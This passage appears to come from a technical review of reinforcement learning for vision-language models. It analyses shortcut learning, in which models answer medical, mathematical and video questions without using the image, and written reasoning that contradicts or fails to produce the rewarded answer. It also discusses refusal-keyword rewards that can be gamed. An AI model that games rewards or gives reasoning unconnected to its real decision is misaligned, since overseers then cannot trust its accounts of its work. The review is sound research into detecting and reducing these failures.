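Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, provide some evidence from tasks other than coordinate plots. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reinforcement learning on four visual tasks, including a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Success in that game rose from 15.6% to 78.1%. The model also got better at answering questions about still images, such as how many holes there were, with gains of up to about 11 points across the four tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on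 expert play did not improve its answers to these questions.

To see what had changed, Zhang and colleagues trained small classifiers to recover the number of holes from the model's internal activations. Accuracy from the vision encoder's output stayed between 66% and 69% throughout training, while accuracy from a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. The language model also attended slightly more to the image than before. Artificially increasing that attention in the untrained model reproduced part of the improvement.

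This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the frozen encoder provided the same information before and after training, and the language model learned to use it better. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't run a blind-training control, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training images.

Ye and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5-VL models, and their best results come from synthetic plots, where a program can move one point without changing anything else. In a natural photograph, it is much harder to change only one fact or to be sure that the question doesn't reveal the answer. They name natural images as the next test of their approach.

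## Medical, mathematical and video answers that ignore the image

Blind training shows how much a model can learn without images. To test whether a trained model uses the image when it answers, researchers ask it the same question twice, once with the real image and once with an altered one, and compare the answers.

Researchers alter the image or video in different ways depending on what they want to know. Replacing the image with a blank canvas removes all visual information, so any accuracy above chance must come from the question, the answer options or general knowledge. Swapping in an image from another question supplies visual information that is usually wrong. Shuffling a video's frames keeps every picture but destroys their order.

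Researchers then measure either how far accuracy falls or how many answers change. These results can differ: if a model changes ten right answers to wrong ones and ten wrong answers to right ones, 20 answers have changed but accuracy is the same. Neither method directly measures whether the model uses the image. An answer can stay the same because both images support it, as when two chest X-rays show normal lungs, or change because the model's answers vary from run to run.

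### Medical questions with blank and swapped images

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) applied this test to three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no medical training. The other two came from *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO to train one on 16,512 text-only exam questions and the other on 115,456 questions about figures in medical papers. A response earned +1 for a correct answer in the required format and −1 otherwise, which gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The text-trained model scored slightly higher than the figure-trained one across six medical image benchmarks (54.9% against 53.7%), which led Zafar and colleagues to ask whether answering the benchmark questions required the images.

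They drew 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question with the real image, with a grey canvas, and with a random image from the same benchmark. The table shows the results on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images.

| Model | Real image | Blank | Swapped | Answers changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 54% | 44% | 45% | 43% |
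| Text-trained | 63% | 51% | 49% | 42% |
| Image-trained | 63% | 44% | 46% | 29% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that the text-trained model exploited shortcuts in the wording, because its score with blank images was 81% of its score with real ones. But the model without medical training also kept 81% of its score (44 of 54). Text training raised both scores by the same proportion, so the 81% figure doesn't show that the training made the model rely more on text.

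The image-trained model's results seem to conflict. The swap changed only 29 of its answers, compared with 43 before training, which suggests that the image mattered less. But the swap lowered its accuracy by 17 points, compared with 9 before, and the blank canvas lowered it by 19, compared with 10. Zafar and colleagues suggest that better text patterns widened the accuracy gap, but this doesn't explain it, because a pattern in the text alone leads to the same answer with either image and so adds equally to both scores.

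The figures are compatible if training mainly removed answer changes that did not affect accuracy, in which case the model may just have become steadier. For accuracy to fall by 17 points after training, at least 17 of the 29 changes must have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Before training, the minimum was 9 of the 43 changes.

Much of this is uncertain because the sample had only 100 questions. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the drop from 43 to 29 has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 27 points. The accuracy gain is also in doubt, because when Huang and colleagues tested the same models on VQA-RAD, training with text lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.7%, and training with images lowered it to 63.5%. The choice of questions or the prompt may explain why the results differ.

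PMC-VQA gives better evidence of a text shortcut. Its training questions are the ones that the image-trained model had practised on.

| Model | Real image | Blank | Swapped | Answers changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 50% | 29% | 25% | 63% |
| Text-trained | 44% | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| Image-trained | 57% | 48% | 44% | 55% |

These questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Without the right image, the first two models did little better than that. Image training raised accuracy by 7 points with real images and 19 points with blank ones, so the model had learned to find the likely option from the text. GPT-3.5, an older language model, wrote the questions from figures and captions. Huang and colleagues warn that many may be simplistic or flawed. They removed questions that a small model always failed or often solved, but didn't check whether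 the rest required the image.

On PathVQA, which covers pathology slides, the text-trained model scored 56% with the right images and 65% with the wrong ones. Zafar and colleagues take this as a sign that relevant images disrupted what the model had learned from text. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −21 to +5 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The model without medical training scored 62% with both the right and the wrong images.

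The image-trained model's lower sensitivity to swaps is more consistent, appearing on all four benchmarks. Average sensitivity fell from 48.2% to 39.8% after image training, but was 50.0% after text training.

The models also described visual content in 68 to 74% of their responses. In 43% of its responses, the image-trained model gave such a description and kept the same answer after the swap, which Zafar and colleagues call hallucinated visual reasoning. But the model kept its answer about as often in responses with a description (60.9%) as in all responses (60.2%). In one example, the question was whether a liver was normal, and an abdominal CT scan was swapped for a chest X-ray. The text-trained model noted that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail but still answered that the liver looked normal, while the image-trained model declined to answer.

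Models can learn such shortcuts without reinforcement learning. In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on questions about gallbladder surgery, such as "What action is the bipolar performing?" The model scored 79.4 on questions about actions with the images and 72.6 without them, because an instrument's name usually indicates what it does. With the images but with a neutral phrase such as "the tool" in place of the name, the score fell to 29.7. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar wording, since the model had trained only on questions that named the instrument.

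### Mathematics problems without the diagrams

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, report a more striking result in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K with GRPO and a variant called DAPO. They kept the images throughout training and removed them only at test time, the reverse of Ye and colleagues' blind training. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks.

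| Model | With images | Black or white canvas | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.0 | not reported | not reported |
| GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

(The published table gives GRPO's text-only score on MathVista as 34.1. The stated drop of 3.5 points and the average both imply 62.0.)

Gao and colleagues call the trained models "blind reasoners" and describe the result as reward hacking, in which the model treats the image as noise. The scores show that the model could solve about as many of these problems without the diagrams. They don't show that it ignored the diagrams when it had them, because it may have solved different problems in the two conditions. Gao and colleagues don't report the share of answers that changed, which would help to settle this.

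The 0.5-point gain from removing the images is also weak evidence that they did harm. DAPO's scores rose on three benchmarks and fell on three, and the whole gain comes from a vision-centred part of MathVerse, where accuracy rose from 51.0 to 54.5. The training run was also unusually poor. The 7-billion-parameter model scored only 1.1 points more than a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, and 6.2 points less than the one trained with GRPO. The GRPO model lost 3.7 points of accuracy without images.

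The experiment also doesn't show that training made the model less dependent on images, because the untrained model's text-only score is missing. Gao and colleagues did test the untrained model with parts of the images masked, and its average score fell from 42.9 to 27.5. They conclude that it relied heavily on visual details. This test isn't directly comparable to the text-only one, because a partly hidden diagram may mislead a model in a way that a missing one can't.

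Many of the problems state the necessary facts in the text. One gives two angles and the fact that two lines are parallel. Another is to pick out the wrong statement about making ammonia, which takes ordinary chemistry knowledge.

Memorisation is another possibility. One example asks about a bar chart of items that two shops sold. Without the chart, the model listed values for four items, which Gao and colleagues label hallucinated. But these values match those the model read from the real chart, including 9 and 5 for one item and 5 and 7 for another, which is very unlikely to happen by guessing. The model may have seen the problem before, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues for another Qwen model, or Gemini 3 Pro may have added the values when Gao and colleagues used it to shorten the responses for publication.

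### Comparing the original image with masked and noisy copies

Gao and colleagues propose adding terms to the training objective that depend on the image. For each question, their program makes two copies of the image, one with random patches masked and one with noise. The model writes its response to the original. The program then computes how probable the model would find each possible next token if it had one of the copies instead. The objective is

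$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.01\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{mask}}) - 0.01\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{noise}}) - 0.05\,(H_{\text{mask}} + H_{\text{noise}})$$

Here $\pi$, $\pi_{\text{mask}}$ and $\pi_{\text{noise}}$ are the model's predictions given the three images, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far two predictions differ, and $H$ measures how uncertain a prediction is. The first new term encourages predictions to change when evidence is removed, and the second encourages them to stay the same when noise leaves the content intact. The last discourages uncertain predictions, because Gao and colleagues feared that the model would otherwise make all its predictions vague.

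The last term works against the first, though. Suppose the next token is either "5" or "7", and the model gives "5" a 90% probability with the original image. The table shows three possible predictions with the masked image.

| Prediction with the masked image | Bonus for changing | Charge for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5" at 90%, as before | 0 | 0.016 | −0.016 |
| "5" at 50% | 0.004 | 0.035 | −0.031 |
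| "5" at 10% | 0.018 | 0.016 | +0.001 |

If the answer depends on the hidden part of the image, the sensible prediction of 50% scores lowest, and a confident switch to the opposite answer scores highest. This assumes that the program adds up both terms over the tokens in the same way; Gao and colleagues specify a sum for the differences but don't say how they combine the uncertainties. The terms reward a particular pattern of change, which a model could produce without reading the original image any better.

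The method still raised accuracy. The figures are averages for the 7-billion-parameter model on the six mathematics benchmarks and four medical ones. PAPO is an earlier method that also compares original and masked images.

| Training | Mathematics | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 59.5 |
| GRPO | 62.0 | 70.4 |
| PAPO | 63.7 | 72.4 |
| GRPO with the masking term | 64.0 | 74.3 |
| GRPO with the noise term | 63.0 | 73.0 |
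| Full method | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Masking 60% of patches worked best for mathematics and 20% for medicine, presumably because heavier masking hides small lesions. How much each component contributes in mathematics is unclear, because another of the paper's tables contradicts the figures above. It lists identical scores on all six benchmarks for the strongest masking, the strongest noise and the full method.

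Gao and colleagues do not report a test of the repaired model without images. If their method makes a model depend on the diagram, removing the diagram should lower its accuracy by more than the 3.7 points lost with GRPO. They report only higher accuracy with images and a review of 50 problems in which Gemini 3 Pro judged the reasoning better grounded. The noise and masking could also have raised accuracy by helping training in general.

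### Video questions with shuffled frames

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked a model's sensitivity to its input during training. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on questions about videos and tested saved checkpoints on 640 separate five-option multiple-choice questions. The test questions came from NExT-QA, a collection about everyday events, and asked about the order or progression of actions. At each checkpoint, the model answered each question once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled.

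For about the first 16 steps, the share of unchanged answers stayed between 75 and 78%. It rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, then settled at about 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve and reached 90%. Xu interprets the rise as a visual shortcut forming suddenly, with the model answering from language patterns or static cues rather than from the video.

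The rise looks real, but shuffling the frames tests only whether the model uses their order. In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) tested another video model, Tarsier-34B, on all of NExT-QA.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video | 79.0% |
| Shuffled frames | 78.5% |
| One random frame | 71.3% |
| Text only | 47.6% |

Shuffling the frames lowered this model's score by half a point, while removing the video lowered it by more than 31. A model can therefore rely on what the frames show and still give the same answers when they are out of order. This is common on video tests. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of the LLaVA-OneVision model kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled.

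*Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort the questions in NExT-QA. Both models answered 34.8% of them correctly without the video, and a further 37.6% correctly both before and after the frames were shuffled. Shuffling turned a right answer into a wrong one for only 8.8%. Xu's selection should contain more of these questions because it targets order, but Xu doesn't report checking how many of the selected questions depend on it. Three quarters of the answers already survived shuffling before training had any visible effect.

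Some of the increase could also come from the model becoming more accurate. Two correct answers to the same question always agree, so a model that answers more questions correctly in either condition will change fewer answers. Xu reports accuracy only for the end of training, which leaves this possibility open.

### A penalty that can reward wrong answers

To suppress the shortcut, Xu subtracted a penalty from the reward:

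$$R = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the required format, $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same when the frames are shuffled, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A response in the required format earns the following rewards.

| Answer | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and changes after shuffling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
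| Correct, and survives shuffling | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At strengths 1 and 2, a wrong answer earns more than a correct answer that stays the same when the video is shuffled. This makes little sense for questions that don't depend on order. If a question asks what colour a dog is, a model that uses the whole video will give the same correct answer for the shuffled version and lose its reward.

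GRPO scales this small difference up into large advantages. Suppose six of eight responses to such a question are correct. Without the penalty, the correct responses have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. At strength 1, the correct responses get a reward of 0 and the wrong ones 0.1, so the advantages become −0.58 and +1.73. The update now discourages the correct answer as strongly as it would encourage it without the penalty. Strength 2 gives the same advantages.

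A strength below 0.9 would avoid this reversal, since a surviving correct answer would still earn more than a wrong one. Xu tested only 0, 1 and 2. The results at the end of training were:

| Strength | Accuracy | Answers unchanged | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 91% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 61% | 67% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 55% | 48% | 38% | 17% |

(The last column is accuracy minus the column before it.)

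The penalty reduced the share of unchanged answers from 91% to 48%, as intended. But it uses the same shuffling as the diagnostic, so the drop shows that the model learned to avoid the penalty and isn't independent evidence that it used the video more.

Accuracy fell by 27 points. Xu argues that the shortcut had inflated accuracy, and that suppressing it removed the inflated part and left answers based on the video. In support, Xu notes that the share of unchanged answers fell more than accuracy did, by 43 points. The last column also offers some support, since correct answers that depended on frame order rose from 4% to 17% of the questions.

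The reward formula predicts the same loss even without any inflation, because it rewards the model for abandoning correct answers wherever frame order doesn't matter, whether those answers came from guesswork or from the video. Correct answers that survived shuffling fell by 40 points, while correct answers that didn't survive rose by only 13, so accuracy fell by 27 points overall. Some of the 13-point rise may not reflect better understanding, since a model could earn full reward by answering correctly when the frames are in order and giving any other answer when it detects that they are scrambled.

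Xu's explanation would be more convincing if the penalised model had improved on questions that clearly depend on the order of the frames. Cores and colleagues built a benchmark of such questions, TVBench, on which a strong model falls to chance when the frames are shuffled. Testing with the video removed would also show how much of the original 82% came from the text alone. Without either test, we can't tell whether the drop in accuracy reflects fewer correct guesses or less ability.

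### Early and late penalties

Xu also tested whether the timing of the penalty matters. Three runs started from checkpoints of the unpenalised model, taken before, during and after the rise in unchanged answers. Each run continued for 50 steps with a penalty strength of 1.

| Start of the penalty | Unchanged answers |
|---|---|
| Before the rise | Fell to 60% |
| During the rise | Fell to about 74–78% |
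| After the rise | Stayed at about 78–88% |

Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervention, after which the shortcut is hard to remove. One possible reason is that GRPO gets no training signal when all responses to a question earn the same reward. If the model has settled on an answer that is correct and does not change under shuffling, all its responses may earn 0. Responses probably vary more earlier in training, so the penalty can still affect what the model learns.

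The main run at strength 1 complicates this conclusion. It had the penalty from the first step, but its share of unchanged answers still rose to about 89% before falling to 67% later in the 150-step run. The penalty reversed the rise when given more time, so the late intervention may have failed only because it stopped after 50 steps.

Each intervention and each penalised run used one seed, so variation between runs could explain part of the pattern. Xu doesn't report accuracy for the three interventions, so the early one, which lowered the share of unchanged answers the most, may also have reduced accuracy the most.

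## Reasoning that does not support the rewarded answer

A model can answer correctly after writing reasoning that points to a different answer. In an example from *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a model had to count the curtains in a room. It found one curtain and no others, concluded that the number was one, and then chose the option for two. Two was correct, so an exact-match reward would have given the response full credit.

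GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces the reasoning along with the rewarded answer, even when the reasoning does not support that answer. Suppose a shelf holds three mugs, and a model writes, "There is a red mug and a blue mug, so the shelf holds two mugs. Answer: 3." The second row of the table shows this response, in a group with three others.

| Reasoning concludes | Answer | Advantage, answer reward | Advantage if the reasoning must also agree |
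|---|---|---|---|
| Three mugs | 3 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Two mugs | 3 | +1 | −0.58 |
| Two mugs | 2 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Two mugs | 2 | −1 | −0.58 |

With the answer reward alone, the update encourages the contradictory response as strongly as the sound one. After a miscount such as "two mugs", the update makes the answer 3 more likely and the answer 2 less likely, so the model learns to contradict its own reasoning. This can happen whenever the model recognises the right answer directly from the image, or guesses it, more reliably than it reaches it by reasoning.

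### Three properties of written reasoning

Researchers often call reasoning "faithful", but they use the word for at least three properties.

| Property | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The reasoning agrees with the answer | A language model reads both, without the image |
| The reasoning is true of the image | A vision-language model checks each statement against the image |
| The reasoning produced the answer | Researchers change or remove the reasoning and see whether the answer changes |

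A response can have one property without the others. If the three mugs are all blue, "two red mugs and one green mug make three" agrees with the answer 3 but is false. An accurate description of the mugs may also have played no part in the answer, if the model would have answered 3 without writing anything. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a 2026 paper on models that control robots, treats agreement between reasoning and output as necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to have produced the output.

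Zhao and colleagues state that they use "faithfulness" to mean only agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Their judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, checks whether the last conclusion in the reasoning matches the answer, not whether either is correct. It counts an empty reasoning section as consistent.

The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91.8% of 600 responses. It was somewhat too strict, marking 65.3% of the responses as consistent, while the annotators marked 70.8%.

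### False captions and false starts

Zhao and colleagues tested five models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning: SpaceR, Video-R1, VLAA-Thinker, ViGoRL-Spatial and Vision-R1 (not the box-drawing method of the same name by Zhan and colleagues). The questions came from five benchmarks on counting and spatial relations. In one condition, the researchers put a false caption, such as "This is an image with five chairs", before the question. In another, they wrote the first sentences of the model's reasoning to favour a wrong answer and had the model continue.

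Both additions lowered accuracy substantially. The neutral caption "This is an image" made little difference, and correct captions raised accuracy, so the effect depended on the content of the text.

The false starts also exposed a trade-off, because the models that kept the most accuracy were those whose reasoning most often disagreed with their answers. When SpaceR was asked where some yellow apples were, it continued from a false start that placed them at the top of the image and concluded that they were at the top, but it correctly answered "bottom right". Its answer was robust because it didn't depend on the reasoning. VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 more often followed the false start to a wrong answer. Ideally, a model would notice the error and correct its reasoning, as Vision-R1 sometimes did.

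False captions caused less disagreement between reasoning and answer, although 10 to 15% of responses still gave a correct answer that was inconsistent with the reasoning. Most of the wrong answers here were consistent with the reasoning, because the model had accepted the false caption.

The same kind of text can move a predicted box. In a test on RefCOCOg, Zhao and colleagues added a sentence that wrongly stated which side of the image the described object was on. The table shows how far the mean IoU fell relative to its value without the sentence.

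| Model | False caption | False start to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |

Written reasoning therefore does influence some answers. SpaceR's boxes depended heavily on a false start, although its answers to multiple-choice questions often survived one.

Four closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy and were more consistent. The comparison is uneven, because Zhao and colleagues could only ask these models to begin with the false sentences, not insert them directly into the reasoning. Following a false caption also doesn't prove that a model ignored the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four bananas in one image but answered zero, because it treated the caption as a premise it had to accept.

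### How agreement changes during training

To see whether reinforcement learning causes the disagreement, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions, using GRPO without a KL penalty. A response earned 0.1 for the required format and 1 if its answer was also correct. During training, accuracy rose, but the share of responses that were both correct and consistent generally declined, even on questions with no added text.

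The drift continued despite two changes to the data. Adding geometry problems raised accuracy on most benchmarks. Adding true and false captions and reasoning to 40% of the spatial and counting questions made the model much more resistant to false captions, but less so to false starts. Zhao and colleagues plot these results as curves without exact figures, and they warn that random seeds sometimes mattered more than the choice of data.

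In a similar run, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (*Faithful GRPO*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only answers and format. Over 1,000 steps, average accuracy on seven spatial benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of responses with inconsistent reasoning rose from 7.4% to 26.1% (24.5% in the paper's abstract). On MindCube, a hard test of spatial reasoning, more than half of the responses were inconsistent.

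Before training, the model scored 64.2% on the same benchmarks when it answered directly and 59.7% when it reasoned first, so it could already answer many of these questions without reasoning. In that case, an answer reward favours responses that reason badly and then give the answer the model would have given anyway. Kancheti and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the rise in both accuracy and disagreement.

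### A bonus for reasoning that leads to the answer

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) found the problem earlier in video, in *GRPO-CARE*. Each of their questions gives video filmed from the viewpoint of someone in the middle of a task and asks what that person should do next. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 6,000 such questions. On the hardest test set, which has new tasks in new surroundings, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 46.7%, compared with 42.7% for supervised fine-tuning. But GPT-4.1, used as a judge, found that the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer in only 57.9% of responses. One response reasoned that the player should move the ball to the golf tee, then answered "hit ball with club".

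That figure isn't comparable with the 26.1% from Kancheti and colleagues, because vague reasoning can fail to support an answer without contradicting it. The table of consistency rates in *GRPO-CARE* covers only models trained with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the training reduced consistency.

The remedy is a bonus based on a second model, a slowly updated copy of the one in training. For each correct response, the copy receives the video, the question and the written reasoning, and the program computes the average probability $p$ that it assigns to the tokens of the answer. The reward is

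$$R = R_{\text{match}} + R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\, R_{\text{match}}\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if $p$ is no more than 0.01 below the average for the correct responses in the group, and 0 otherwise. The program caps $p$ at 0.95, so that the model gains nothing by pushing it higher.

Suppose three of four responses are correct, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Their average is 0.7, so the first two earn the bonus. If all four have the right format, their advantages are +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. Without the bonus, all three correct responses would get +0.58. With the bonus, the update neither reinforces nor discourages the third response.

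The best of several poor explanations always qualifies because the standard is relative. The copy also receives the video as well as the reasoning, so it can assign the answer a high probability even when the reasoning contributes nothing.

Chen, Ge and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, which they argue constrains long reasoning more than it constrains a short answer. Accuracy in the table is for the hardest test set.

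| Training | Accuracy | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Reward if the copy reaches the right answer from the reasoning | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 53.4% | 82.4% |

According to the paper, GRPO-CARE raises consistency by 24.5 points, but removing the KL penalty alone accounts for 12.1 of them. Removing the penalty is not a general fix, because Zhao and colleagues trained without one and agreement still declined. The run in the third row had the most consistent reasoning but was less accurate than the run with no consistency reward. Chen, Ge and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of generating a new answer each time.

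The gain in consistency is more convincing than one measured by the training bonus itself, because GPT-4.1, which judged consistency, took no part in the training. But it judged only whether the reasoning supported the answer, and reasoning can support an answer even when it makes false statements about the video.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) uses another check. It keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the answer options and has the model answer again. Training with this reward raised average accuracy over plain GRPO by 2.2 points on video and 1.5 on mathematics. *CORA* (2026) instead trains a small separate model to score whether the reasoning and answer agree. None of these rewards is strictly verifiable, because each relies on a model's output.

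### Consistency as a constraint

Kancheti and colleagues set minimum levels for the quality of the reasoning. Training maximises the usual reward while trying to keep at least 95% of correct responses consistent. Further constraints cover the truth of statements about the image and, where the data include boxes, the overlap of boxes cited in the reasoning. The advantage of a response is

$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \lambda_k A_k$$

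Here $A_k$ is the advantage computed from quality score $k$ alone, and $\lambda_k$ is its weight. After each batch, the program adjusts the weight according to the gap between the target $\tau_k$ and the batch average $\bar{c}_k$:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar{c}_k)$$

The weights start at 1 and stay between 0 and 5. If 75% of the correct responses in a batch are consistent, the weight on consistency rises by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. Once the average exceeds 95%, the weight falls.

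| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format rewards | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and box rewards added | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and box rewards multiplied in | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency constraint alone | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| All constraints, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| All constraints, adjusted weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Kancheti and colleagues' results only weakly support their argument that ordinary reward terms force a trade-off with accuracy and that constraints avoid it. Adding the extra rewards removed most of the inconsistency and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, a drop that could easily be chance. Fixed weights, which enforce no minimum, gave slightly better consistency than adjusted ones.

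Normalising each score separately, as Liu and colleagues proposed in *GDPO*, may have helped more. It keeps a score with a small spread from disappearing beside one with a large spread. When every response in a group has the same score, the advantages are still 0, so separate normalisation can't recover a signal, although Kancheti and colleagues also claim that it does.

### Reasoning that is coherent and false

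A consistency judge that never sees the image will accept false statements that lead to the given answer. Kancheti and colleagues' judge does this by design. They apply it only to responses with correct answers, because a model could otherwise satisfy the consistency constraint with wrong answers and matching reasoning. Responses that reach the right answer through false statements can still pass.

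They therefore measured truth separately, by having GPT-5.4 check each visual statement against the image. After ordinary GRPO, 72.7% of the statements were true, and with all the constraints 86.0% were. The fully constrained model's reasoning almost always agreed with its answers, but about one in seven of its statements was false. On MindCube, about 40% were false. For TreeVGR, an earlier model, 81.9% of the statements were true, but the reasoning disagreed with the answer in 26.0% of responses.

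A consistency reward can make a model more likely to accept false text. Zhao and colleagues trained a model that earned credit for a correct answer only if Qwen3 found the reasoning consistent, as in the last column of the mug table. This kept reasoning and answers aligned. When they also added true and false captions to the training questions, training became unstable and the model began to copy the captions. Shown carrot sticks with a caption that called them celery sticks, it called them celery sticks in both its reasoning and its answer. A model trained with the same captions but no consistency reward wrote its own description of the picture and answered correctly.

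The celery response would have received no reward in training because its answer is wrong. But copying a true caption satisfies both checks, and half of the added captions were true. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this made copying the easiest way to earn the reward, and that the model couldn't distinguish true captions from false ones.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

Agreement and truth can both be judged from a finished response, but finding out whether the reasoning produced the answer requires an intervention. Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a single empty remark. On CV-Bench, the accuracy of the five trained models changed by between −1.3 and +1.5 points, so most correct answers there probably didn't need the reasoning. On questions that take several steps, two models improved by more than 5 points without it. As in the tests without diagrams, these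 averages don't show whether any single answer depended on its reasoning.

*Position* (2026) describes a more specific test, which changes the factors cited as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. If a model's stated reason for answering "lamp" is that the lamp stands nearest the shelves, moving the lamp away should change its answer.

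*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) measured all three aspects on the same four models, using this kind of test for the third. The scores are averages over the four models.

| Training | Reasoning true of the image | Reasoning agrees with the decision | Decision responds to changes in the cited evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 90.3% | 75.1% |
| GRPO, answers only | 67.6% | 91.8% | 59.2% |
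| Fine-tuning on written reasoning | 79.3% | 99.1% | 65.7% |

Here GRPO did not reduce agreement between the reasoning and the decision, so the decline in the spatial experiments isn't inevitable. But both kinds of training made decisions less responsive to the evidence that the reasoning cited. A developer who measured only agreement would have missed this, because after fine-tuning the reasoning matched the decision almost every time.

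Even this test doesn't isolate the effect of the written text on the model's decision. A model could base its decision directly on the image, change that decision when the evidence changes, and write an accurate explanation that had no effect on it. The false starts test this possibility more directly because they change the reasoning and leave the image unchanged.

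## A controlled comparison of reward designs

Experiments on boxes, clicks and written reasoning have used different models, data and rewards, so it is hard to tell how much each of these contributes to reward hacking. The closest to a controlled comparison is *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026). They trained one family of models at four sizes, with several rewards and three algorithms, although some of their comparisons change more than one thing at a time.

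### Questions to answer or refuse

In the main task, a model receives an image and a question, and should answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. Yao and colleagues took the questions from four existing safety benchmarks. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, sorted them into harmless, ambiguous and risky, and wrote a reference response to each. Harmless questions got a normal answer, ambiguous ones an answer with a short safety note, and risky ones a brief refusal.

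The experiment trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate 2,439 reference responses, 88% of them to harmless questions. GRPO training then used 649 questions, 415 harmless and 234 risky, with eight responses per question and a KL weight of 0.04. The test had 320 new questions, three quarters of them harmless. Another version added ambiguous questions to both the GRPO training and the test.

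### From refusal phrases to visual evidence

For every reward, a program first checks whether the response is a refusal by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unable to". This search also flags responses that are not refusals, such as "The child is unable to reach the shelf" or a response that opens with "I cannot recommend this" and then gives dangerous instructions. The program then assigns a behaviour score, $b$, which depends on the risk label.

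| Question | Outcome reward: refusal | Outcome reward: answer | Other rewards: refusal | Other rewards: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |

The outcome reward adds only a term for the form of the text:

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = b + s$$

Here $s$ deducts 0.01 for every word, adds 0.1 if the response has more than five words, and deducts 0.3 if fewer than 30% of its words are distinct. Nothing in this reward depends on whether an answer is right, so it is much weaker than the exact-match reward, and results from it don't carry over to exact matching.

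The answer-keyword reward compares the response with the reference:

$$R_{\text{keyword}} = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{c} + s$$

where $c$ is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the response. Common words such as "the" count too.

The evidence reward adds two terms about the image:

$$R_{\text{evidence}} = R_{\text{keyword}} + 0.75\sqrt{v} - 1.6\,u$$

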